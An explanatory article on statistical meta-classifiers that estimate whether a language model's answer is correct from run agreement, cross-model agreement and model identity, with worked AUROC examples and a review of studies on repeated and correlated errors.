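# Classifiers that predict whether a language model's output is correct from how consistently it answers

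## What the classifier predicts and what it is given

A meta-classifier is a small statistical model that estimates how likely it is that a language model's output is correct. It is usually a logistic regression, a formula that converts a weighted sum of a few numbers into a probability between 0 and 1. Its evidence is indirect, mostly whether the language model gives the same answer when asked again and whether other language models give it too. It does not check the output's reasoning or look anything up.

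Suppose a hospital gives a language model the notes of a patient with lung cancer ten times, each time asking for a treatment recommendation. The model recommends one treatment seven times, a second twice and a third once. An oncologist could check whether the most frequent recommendation is right by tracing the notes through the treatment guideline. In *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025), physicians did this for 121 patients, taking 46.5 minutes per patient on average, at $500 an hour. If physicians did this for every output, the hospital would not need the language model. The meta-classifier instead tries to estimate how likely the most frequent recommendation is to be correct, given that the model produced it seven times out of ten.

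Each of the ten readings is a *run*, one sampled answer to the prompt. Runs can differ because the software picks each next word partly at random. The oncologist's answer is the *ground truth*, and the *correctness label* of an output is 1 if the output matches the ground truth and 0 if not. The seven-tenths is a *feature*, a description of the output that anyone can work out without the ground truth. This feature is called run agreement. Two others are cross-model agreement, the share of other models that give the same answer, and model identity, which records which model answered.

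Each *row* consists of one model's output for one patient, together with that output's features and correctness label. For example, a row might contain a run agreement of 0.7, a cross-model agreement of 0.43 (three of the seven other models), the model name GPT-4.1, and the label 1. If eight models answer for a patient, there are eight rows for that patient.

With Y for the correctness label and x for the features, the quantity to estimate is

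$$P(Y = 1 \mid x)$$

Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, start from the probability that a response is correct given the full text of the question and the response, but they give their classifier a list of features instead of the text. Two outputs with the same features therefore get the same probability, even if one recommends surgery and the other chemotherapy. That probability estimates the share of outputs with those features that are correct.

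That share can be far from the run agreement. If 40 training rows have a run agreement of 0.7 and 14 of them carry the label 1, the sensible estimate from that feature alone is 0.35. A model can also repeat a mistake every time. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and drew three extra answers to each. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra answers agreed with the error. The sample is tiny, but a single such case is enough to show that agreement and correctness differ. Measuring how closely they are related on a given task requires labelled cases.

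Whoever builds the classifier must also choose which of the ten answers the label describes. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) use the most common answer. Mbacke and colleagues instead grade a first answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next word, and use 20 further answers only to measure how much the model's answers vary.

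The labels also depend on what counts as a match with the reference answer. For a treatment from a fixed guideline, an exact match is enough. Free text needs a rule, which may be rough. *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2024) counts an answer as correct if its word-overlap score with the reference exceeds 0.3. Automatic graders also make mistakes. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026), people checked 200 automatic grades and found five wrong. In all five, the grader had marked a correct mathematics answer as incorrect because of its formatting. A meta-classifier trained on such labels learns to predict the grade, including the grader's mistakes.

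### Training with labels, use without them

Unell and colleagues describe their classifier as working "without requiring ground truth labels at test time". The classifier learned from many patients with ground truth labels, but it doesn't need a label for a new patient.

| | Training | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Past cases with an expert's answer | New cases without one |
| Runs | Several per model and case | Several per model and case |
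| Features | Run agreement, cross-model agreement, model identity | The same, by the same calculation |
| Ground truth | The expert's answer | None |
| Correctness label | 1 or 0 | Unknown |
| What the meta-classifier does | Adjusts its weights to fit the labels | Applies the fixed weights to give a probability |

The phrase "test time" obscures the fact that testing the classifier also requires labels. To measure how good the classifier is, a developer must hold back some labelled cases from training, have the classifier score them, and compare the scores with the labels. The developer therefore needs ground truth for both training and testing before the system goes into use.

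Ground truth is mostly unavailable after a model is deployed. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, observe that comparison with ground truth typically happens before deployment and is poorly suited to monitoring a live system. Scores computed from the model's outputs are available as soon as it answers.

Mbacke and colleagues also argue that people should test a language model on labelled examples before using it, so the examples needed to train a classifier will already exist. This is persuasive for the public question sets they use, which have about 4,000 to 10,000 questions each. It is less persuasive with 121 patients, because each patient used for training leaves one fewer for testing.

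### AUROC, counted by hand

The usual measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Del and colleagues define it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. By convention, a tie counts as half.

Take six outputs. The three correct ones have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three wrong ones have 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs:

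| | Wrong, 0.7 | Wrong, 0.5 | Wrong, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, 0.9** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Correct, 0.7** | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| **Correct, 0.4** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entries add up to 6.5, which divided by 9 gives 0.72. A classifier that scored every correct output above every wrong one would get 1. One that scored at random would get about 0.5, and one that gave all outputs the same score would get exactly 0.5, because every pair would be a tie. The lung cancer classifier averages 0.804, which is equivalent to ranking about four pairs in five correctly.

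AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all six scores would leave it at 0.72, even though they would then represent very different probabilities, so a high AUROC does not guarantee that an output with a score of 0.8 is right 80% of the time. Del and colleagues chose AUROC because they wanted to compare signals that do not share a scale.

### Asking the model, asking a judge, reading the activations

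The alternative that needs the least computation is to ask the language model how sure it is, which is called verbalized confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave a confidence for each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. The four should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 198% and 315% when the option appeared as the model's own answer, and to between 135% and 243% when it appeared as a user's. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small models for a confidence from 0 to 100 and got 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. When they asked in two other formats, the rankings of the answers by confidence barely correlated between formats.

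Stated confidence is still a useful signal. Del and colleagues tested three reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. On science and technology tasks, confidence stated in a single run reached an AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.666 for agreement between two runs. Averaging agreement and stated confidence from the same two runs gave 0.802. Meyer and colleagues also found that stated confidence predicted correctness much better than agreement did on their 100 questions.

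Which signal is better seems to depend on the task. For GPT-4.1, Mbacke and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Question set | Stated confidence | Best score from variation between answers | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSense QA (multiple choice) | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 |

The ranking of the two signals reverses between the two comparisons, but the classifier outperforms both each time. Its inputs were the variation scores and the language model's record on similar past questions. Stated confidence can also be a feature, so a meta-classifier could incorporate it rather than compete with it.

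A second option is a model judge, another language model that reads the question and the answer and decides whether the answer is correct. Unlike a meta-classifier, the judge has to know the subject. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two models to mark their own and each other's answers to exam questions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked both sets more accurately, which they attributed to its knowing more of the answers. A judge without a reference answer tends to accept wrong answers, according to earlier work cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026). Bouchard and Chauhan found that scores based on consistency or word probabilities reliably beat judges on their question sets, though stronger judges may have narrowed that gap since 2025. A competent judge may be hard to find for lung cancer guidelines, because the best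 models in the study matched the oncologists' treatment for only 36% of patients.

The third option is to use the language model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer of the network produces as the model processes text. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes a linear probe that takes the activations from one layer at one position in the text and fits one weight per number so that the weighted sum predicts success. This leaves the language model itself unchanged. The probe is trained on correctness labels, much as a meta-classifier is, but with different inputs.

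Probes may well be the stronger method where they can be used. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia, using activations from after the question and before the first word of the answer, in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes beat both stated confidence and methods that use only text, and also worked on other sets of knowledge questions. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that non-linear probes trained on one question set beat conventional probes in five of six tests on two other sets.

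A probe needs the model's activations, but six of the eight model configurations in the lung cancer study came from OpenAI, which does not give customers those models' activations. A probe is also tied to the model it was fitted on, because the numbers in another model's activations have different meanings, whereas run agreement is a share between 0 and 1 for any model.

### Origin

Modern work on this problem largely starts with Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. They tried two ways to get a model to predict its own correctness. In the first, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability the model assigned to "true". In the second, they showed it only the question and asked whether it would know the answer. To train the model for this second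 task, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times as "known" and 10 times as "unknown". They then fine-tuned the model on these labels, with an extra output for the prediction.

The largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but the same predictor scored 0.606 on a different task, guessing the last word of a passage. Its score on that task rose to 0.853 only after training that included the task and others.

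Fine-tuning requires the model's weights, but a method that Pedapati and colleagues introduced in 2024 does not. They put each question to the model several times, both in its original form and with small changes, such as paraphrasing it or reordering its sentences. Then they counted the distinct meanings among the answers and measured how much their wording overlapped. A logistic regression on these features, trained on 1,000 labelled examples, beat every earlier text-only estimator they tested on all 16 pairings of a model with a question-answering set. The earlier estimators had not learned from correctness labels, so part of the gain probably comes from the labels. *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (2024) sorts the text-only methods into two families, those that measure consistency and those that ask the model to reflect on its answer.

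Estimating a model's reliability from outside would be a disadvantage if the model had information about its own reliability that outside estimators lacked. Kadavath and colleagues found a small effect of this kind: their models were somewhat better at predicting their own success than another model's. Xiao and colleagues later found almost no such effect in larger models. Given only the question, Meta's Llama3-70B predicted whether it would answer correctly with 77.6% accuracy, while Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness with 78.2% accuracy. If that holds generally, an outside estimator loses little by being outside, and what matters is which signals it gets. In the regressions of Pedapati and colleagues, the top feature on two of the four question-answering sets was also the simplest, the overlap between answers to an unchanged prompt.

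## Agreement between repeated runs of one model

To calculate run agreement, give the model the same prompt k times, count how often each answer occurs, and divide the largest count by k:

$$\text{run agreement} = \frac{\max_t c(t)}{k}$$

Here c(t) is the number of runs that gave answer t. For the ten runs that split 7, 2 and 1, the largest count is 7, so run agreement is 0.7. How the other three runs split doesn't affect the score, so a split of 7 and 3 also gives 0.7.

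With k runs, the lowest possible score is 1/k, because the most common answer occurs at least once. Ten runs with ten different answers score 0.1. Unell and colleagues, who use ten runs for every model and patient, describe a score of 0 as complete disagreement, but their formula cannot produce a 0. The minimum is higher when there are fewer possible answers than runs. If ten runs answer a four-option question, at least three must give the same answer, so the minimum is 0.3.

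Ten runs also measure agreement only roughly. If a model has a 70% chance of giving a particular answer, the number of times it gives that answer in ten runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the answer could easily appear five or nine times in a second set of ten. More runs reduce this noise. When Del and colleagues drew more runs per question in their mathematics tests, the AUROC of agreement, averaged over three question sets, rose from 0.706 to 0.794.

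The score also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At a temperature of 0, a model nearly always repeats its answer, right or wrong, so run agreement is close to 1 for every case. Unell and colleagues use a temperature of 1.0, and most of the studies below use temperatures between 0.5 and 1.0. An agreement of 0.8 at one temperature is not equivalent to 0.8 at another, so a meta-classifier needs the same temperature in training and in use.

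### Overlap between multi-step answers

In the lung cancer study, a recommendation is the last step of a path through the guideline's decision tree. Two runs can reach the same treatment by different steps, and run agreement on the treatment misses this. Unell and colleagues therefore also compute a path overlap. With V₁ to V_k for the sets of steps in the k runs, it is the number of steps that all runs share, divided by the number of different steps that occur in any run:

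$$\text{path overlap} = \frac{|V_1 \cap \dots \cap V_k|}{|V_1 \cup \dots \cup V_k|}$$

Suppose nine runs give the same five-step path, and the tenth gives a five-step path that includes three of those steps. All ten runs share three of the seven distinct steps, so the path overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. If the tenth run also ends in a different treatment, run agreement on the treatment is still 0.9.

One outlier has this much effect because a step counts as shared only if every run contains it. Averaging the overlap over all 45 pairs of runs would reduce the outlier's effect. The 36 pairs among the nine identical paths score 1 and the nine pairs that include the outlier score 3/7, so the average is 0.89. With the original formula, an extra run can lower the path overlap but never raise it, so scores from five runs and from ten runs are not comparable. The formula also ignores the order of the steps.

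Unell and colleagues correlated both measures with accuracy for each of their eight model configurations. The mean correlation was 0.675 for agreement on the treatment and 0.540 for path overlap. Most of the gap comes from DeepSeek-R1, whose correlations were 0.129 and −0.647. Without it, the means are 0.753 and 0.709. Very high correlations, such as 0.923 for GPT-4.1's treatment agreement, are hard to reach when each patient's result is either 0 or 1, so they probably describe averages over groups of patients with similar agreement. Averaging removes the variation within each group, so the relationship for a single patient is likely to be much weaker.

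### Free text and semantic entropy

Counting identical free-text answers would treat "lobectomy" and "surgical removal of one lobe of the lung" as two answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by grouping answers by meaning and then measuring how widely the runs spread across the groups.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) gives a typical procedure. A small language model estimates, for each pair of answers, the probability that one follows from the other. Two answers go into the same group only if this probability exceeds 0.5 in both directions. "Surgery" follows from "lobectomy", but "lobectomy" does not follow from "surgery", so these two would land in different groups. With p_c for the share of runs in group c, semantic entropy is

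$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

The entropy is 0 if all runs fall into one group and log k if each run has its own group, so high entropy means low agreement. Dividing by log k puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The split of 7, 2 and 1 then scores 0.35, compared with 0.27 for a split of 7 and 3 and 0.41 for a split of 7, 1, 1 and 1. Entropy therefore differs between these splits even though their run agreement is the same.

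On five question sets, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports AUROCs for semantic entropy from 0.724 to 0.842, with the highest on biomedical questions. The AUROC depends heavily on how answers are grouped. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) compares the usual method of deciding whether answers are equivalent with a replacement. Averaged over 18 pairings of a model with a question set, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.610 with the usual method and 0.726 with the replacement.

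Farquhar and colleagues present semantic entropy as a way to find confabulations, meaning wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that another run would probably give a different one. They do not claim that it detects every error, and agreement between runs has the same limit.

### Repeated wrong answers

Agreement is evidence of correctness when right answers tend to match and wrong ones tend to differ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of arithmetic, where several derivations lead to the same correct result. A slip can happen at any step, so wrong results usually differ. Guesses are also less likely to match when there are more possible answers. Two random guesses at an integer from 0 to 999 match one time in a thousand, while two random guesses on a four-option question match a quarter of the time.

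Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, calculates how far guessing limits the AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Assume that a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses on the rest. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, then K = (a − c)/(1 − c). Nothing in the output distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so those comparisons contribute only a half, and the best possible AUROC is

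$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Google's Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of a set of four-option science questions correctly. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew 18% of the answers, and more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. A classifier that can't tell lucky guesses from wrong answers could then reach an AUROC of at most 0.735. Agreement between runs reached 0.605.

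A more serious limit is that a model can repeat the same wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 100 cases. In 60 of them nearly all runs give the right answer, in 20 nearly all runs give the same wrong answer, and in the remaining 20 the runs give varied answers. A user who accepts only high-agreement answers accepts 80, of which 60 (75%) are right. Running each case a thousand times would not raise that figure, because it would only confirm more precisely that the model nearly always gives those 20 wrong answers. A stricter threshold would not help either, since the repeated errors score as high as the correct answers.

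A meta-classifier whose only feature is run agreement has the same problem. After training on such cases, it would give each of the 80 answers a probability of about 0.75 of being correct. That probability is right on average, but it doesn't distinguish the 60 correct answers from the 20 wrong ones. To distinguish them, the classifier needs a feature on which they differ, such as whether other models give the same answer.

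Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how extra runs affect accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The most common of 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B. This happens when the answer a model gives most often is wrong. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of runs and one particular wrong answer in 50%, the most common of 64 answers is right only about 3% of the time. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen, because taking the most common answer helped a great deal on a minority of questions.

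In both models, high agreement was weak evidence that an answer was correct. When at least three-quarters of the runs agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama's result deserves less weight because its individual answers were right 27% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied repeated errors separately. They call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.54 on test sets where all the errors were self-consistent, and between 0.82 and 0.92 where none were. The low figures follow largely from the definition, because self-consistent errors have the highest possible agreement and a correct answer can at best tie with them.

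Their comparison of model sizes is more informative. As Qwen and Llama models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If this continues in newer models, checking for agreement will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

### Ding's audit of the GPT-4.1 family

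In a July 2026 audit, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding tested run agreement on a much larger scale, analysing 265,000 runs that 53 members of a graduate computer science course had produced for an assignment. Each member compared two conditions: GPT-4.1 nano against the larger GPT-4.1 mini, mini with and without an instruction to reason step by step, or mini against the full GPT-4.1. They drew 50 runs per question on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, an American mathematics competition with integer answers. The assignments overlapped, so an average of 2.5 members tested each combination of question and condition.

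Ding measured how agreement between runs correlated with whether the most common answer was right. The rank correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set. They were generally higher on AIME, where runs rarely agree by chance.

A rank correlation ρ with a 0-or-1 label can be converted to an AUROC. If p is the base rate, the share of outputs that are correct, and no two scores are equal, then

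$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\rho}{2\sqrt{3p(1-p)}}$$

Ties make the AUROC lower than this, so Ding's weakest correlation, for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, corresponds to an AUROC of at most 0.62, and the strongest, for mini on AIME, to at most 0.87. Usefulness thus varies widely even within one family of models and one way of counting.

The GPQA results show where agreement failed:

| Model and prompt | Mean run agreement | Wrong, all answers | Wrong, agreement of 0.8 or more | Rank correlation |
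|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 60% | 50% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 48% | 36% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 0.79 | 42% | 28% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 52% | 48% | 0.20 |

GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement between runs, but selecting its high-agreement answers reduced the error rate only from 52% to 48%. One reason is that 77% of its answers passed this filter. When most agreement scores are close to the maximum, there is little variation by which to rank the answers.

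Many of these errors also recurred when someone else ran the model with a differently worded prompt. On 28% of the GPQA questions, everyone who ran GPT-4.1 got a confident wrong answer, meaning that agreement was at least 0.8 but no more than 30% of the runs were right. More runs would not remove errors this stable. Ding warns that a few of the questions seem ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, so not all of these cases are the model's mistakes.

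Part of the agreement came from the position of the options. In a control experiment, Ding ran each of 48 GPQA questions 50 times in the original option order and 50 times in each of two shuffled orders, and tracked the content of the option the model chose. When the options were shuffled, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. The most common answer had the same content in all the orders for only 35% of questions with mini, compared with 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever its content. With 48 questions, the intervals around the accuracies overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But runs of an identical prompt all use the same option order, so agreement between them cannot reveal a preference that depends on that order.

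The audit's main weakness is its data. The runners wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record which version of each model they used or when. To check whether an unrecorded change of version explained the result, Ding reran GPT-4.1 and mini on 48 GPQA questions, 20 times each, and logged the versions. Both were right 48% of the time, but GPT-4.1 had the higher mean agreement, 0.89 against 0.82. Its rank correlation was again lower, 0.35 against 0.41, though with so few questions that gap could easily be due to chance.

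GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is not a reasoning model. Ding added a small test of three newer Claude models, with ten runs on each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had a mean agreement of 0.94 and was wrong on 36% of its high-agreement answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers, and its rank correlation of 0.74 was higher than any in the main audit. Agreement was again less informative for the most consistent model, but Sonnet's result shows that it can predict correctness well on the same difficult questions.

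### Agreement against stated confidence on trivia

The small September 2026 study by Meyer and colleagues, in which stated confidence predicted correctness better than agreement did, tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on TriviaQA questions. The researchers checked every apparent error by hand and dropped one disputed question, leaving 99.

| Model | Agreement with three extra answers | Stated confidence | Average of the two |
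|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.765 | 0.956 | 0.973 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.790 | 0.937 | 0.926 |

DeepSeek's AUROC is low almost entirely because it repeated some of its errors. All three extra answers agreed with four of its nine errors, so those four got the top score. A correct answer can only tie with them, so the AUROC could not have exceeded (4 × ½ + 5)/9, or 0.778, even if every correct answer had scored higher than the other five errors. For Sonnet, all three extra answers agreed with two of eight errors, and the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.875. The rest of Sonnet's shortfall is probably due to the coarseness of the score, which can take only four values with three extra answers.

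Each model made only eight or nine errors, so one error more or less in the unanimous group would shift these maximums by about 0.06. Ding also compared the two signals on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini. There, agreement had the higher rank correlation with correctness (0.31 against 0.21), though the intervals around both were wide. The trivia result is therefore poor evidence that agreement is generally the weaker signal.

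### Reasoning models and newer models

Reasoning models make fewer errors, but the errors they make seem to be more repetitive. Althoubi tested this with Alibaba's Qwen3, which can answer with or without a chain of reasoning from the same weights, so that nothing else differs between the two conditions. The experiment covered two model sizes and five question sets, with eight runs per question. For a question with n wrong runs, of which n_a gave the wrong answer a, the chance that two wrong runs match is

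$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If five runs are wrong and four of them give the same answer, C is 12/20, or 0.6. Turning reasoning on raised average C in all ten comparisons, typically by 0.13. On GPQA with the larger model, it rose from 0.61 to 0.74, while the share of questions on which fewer than half the runs were right fell from 37% to 14%.

Reasoning modestly weakened agreement as a signal. Pooled over the four question sets other than the main mathematics set, its AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.805 for the smaller model and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the larger one. On GPQA alone it hardly changed, and the confidence intervals don't show a clear advantage for answering without reasoning on any single set. Agreement still appears to be of some use when models reason, since its AUROC was above 0.7 on both multiple-choice sets for all four reasoning models in the study.

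In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. They compared the answer to the original question with the answers to three altered versions, such as paraphrases, translations or reordered options, rather than rerunning an identical prompt. The consistency score was at least 0.8 for 60% of the errors, and in 78% of those the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

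The 60% sounds worse than it is, because 90% of all answers scored that high. Of these, 5.8% were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest. Accepting only the consistent answers would cut the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%. Raising the threshold further has little effect. Consistent errors made up 7.2% of all answers at a threshold of 0.5 and still 5.05% at a threshold of 1.

Among answers with high agreement, about 6% were wrong in the finance study and 48% were wrong for GPT-4.1 on GPQA. Much of that gap reflects question difficulty, since the models answered 91% of the finance questions correctly but only 48% of the GPQA ones. The lung cancer task, on which the best models matched the oncologists for 36% of patients, is closer to GPQA in difficulty. Its one advantage is that the oncologists' answers include 48 different treatments, so wrong recommendations can vary more across runs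 than on a four-option question.

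## Agreement between models, and the identity of the model

A second model can expose an error that the first repeats in every run, provided it does not make the same mistake. Cross-model agreement turns this check into a number. If M models answer a case and one model's most common answer is t, then that model's row gets

$$\text{cross-model agreement} = \frac{\text{number of other models whose most common answer is } t}{M-1}$$

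Suppose five of eight models recommend chemotherapy, two recommend surgery and one recommends radiotherapy. Each chemotherapy row gets 4/7, or 0.57, because four of the seven other models agree. Each surgery row gets 1/7, and the radiotherapy row gets 0.

Some researchers compute one value per case instead. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, use the share of all models that give the majority answer, which would be 5/8 here. This measures only the majority answer's support and can't score the lone radiotherapy recommendation, so a meta-classifier with one row per model needs the first formula.

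Take again the model that gave 80 consistent answers, of which 60 (75%) were right. Now add a second model that agrees with 48 of the 60 right answers, and accept only the answers on which both models agree. The result depends on how many of the 20 repeated errors the second model shares:

| Repeated errors that the second model shares | Answers accepted | Share of these that are right |
|---|---|---|
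| 2 of 20 | 50 | 96% |
| 10 of 20 | 58 | 83% |
| 16 of 20 | 64 | 75% |

In the last row, the second model adds no information, because it agrees with four-fifths of the errors and four-fifths of the right answers. In every row, the check also makes the user reject 12 right answers.

### How much models' errors overlap

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the overlap. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of cases on which both are wrong is

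$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives:

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Errors of the better model on which the other is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.30 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.46 | 3.5% | 30% |
| 0.69 (the maximum for these error rates) | 5% | 0% |

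A moderate correlation therefore removes much of the benefit of consulting a second model. The table covers only yes-or-no questions, where two wrong models must agree. With 48 possible treatments, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, and cross-model agreement would then be low, as it should be for wrong answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a question incorrectly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions mostly had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies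 and had different architectures. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right, so comparing the similarity of different pairs requires a correction. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

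$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

Two independent models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would both be right on 64% of them and pick the same wrong option on about 1%, so they would agree on 65%. If two models with that accuracy agree on 80%, κ is 0.42. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models only with models from other developers, and still found that κ rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the rise.

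A meta-classifier does not need this correction, because shared errors in its training cases lower its probabilities automatically. But it can't recover the information that independent errors would have provided.

Later papers measure how strongly errors correlate between runs of the same model and between different models. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the correlation was 0.68 between runs of one model and 0.47 between models from different families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for numerical estimates, with correlations of about 0.9 between two draws from one model and 0.6 between different models on three of four datasets. A second model is therefore a better check than a second run, but its errors are still far from independent of the first model's.

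Choosing a model from another family helps less than one might expect. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested models that read both images and text, and Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Study | Error correlation within a family | Across families |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 |
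| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared errors, using linear probes on the activations of 15 open-weight models. With one type of probe, such pairing lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the accuracy of the second model matters more than who made it.

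Adding more models also has diminishing returns. A standard formula treats n models with an average error correlation of ρ as equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten models acting as judges and concluded that they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, which matches the formula. At Chen's correlation of 0.46, eight models would be equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. The lung cancer study's eight configurations may be equivalent to even fewer, since six came from one company, although nobody seems to have measured their error correlation.

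Average correlation also understates how often every model fails at once. Chen gave 67 models 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and faulty reference answers can make every model look wrong.

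When every model gets a question wrong, they may give different wrong answers, but they can also agree on the same one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models can also agree on wrong answers when the ground truth is an expert's judgement. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed students' difficulties in 100 mathematics tutoring items. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.76 to 0.78 with each other, but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. Ding also found that GPT and Claude models shared confident errors more often than chance would explain.

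### Whether cross-model agreement adds to run agreement

The best evidence that comparing models adds to what a model's own consistency shows comes from *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. When a model's own runs agreed, the other models disagreed with it more on wrong answers than on right ones. Their disagreement can therefore help flag wrong answers that a model gives consistently, which its own consistency misses. Adding the two signals together ranked answers better than the model's own consistency did.

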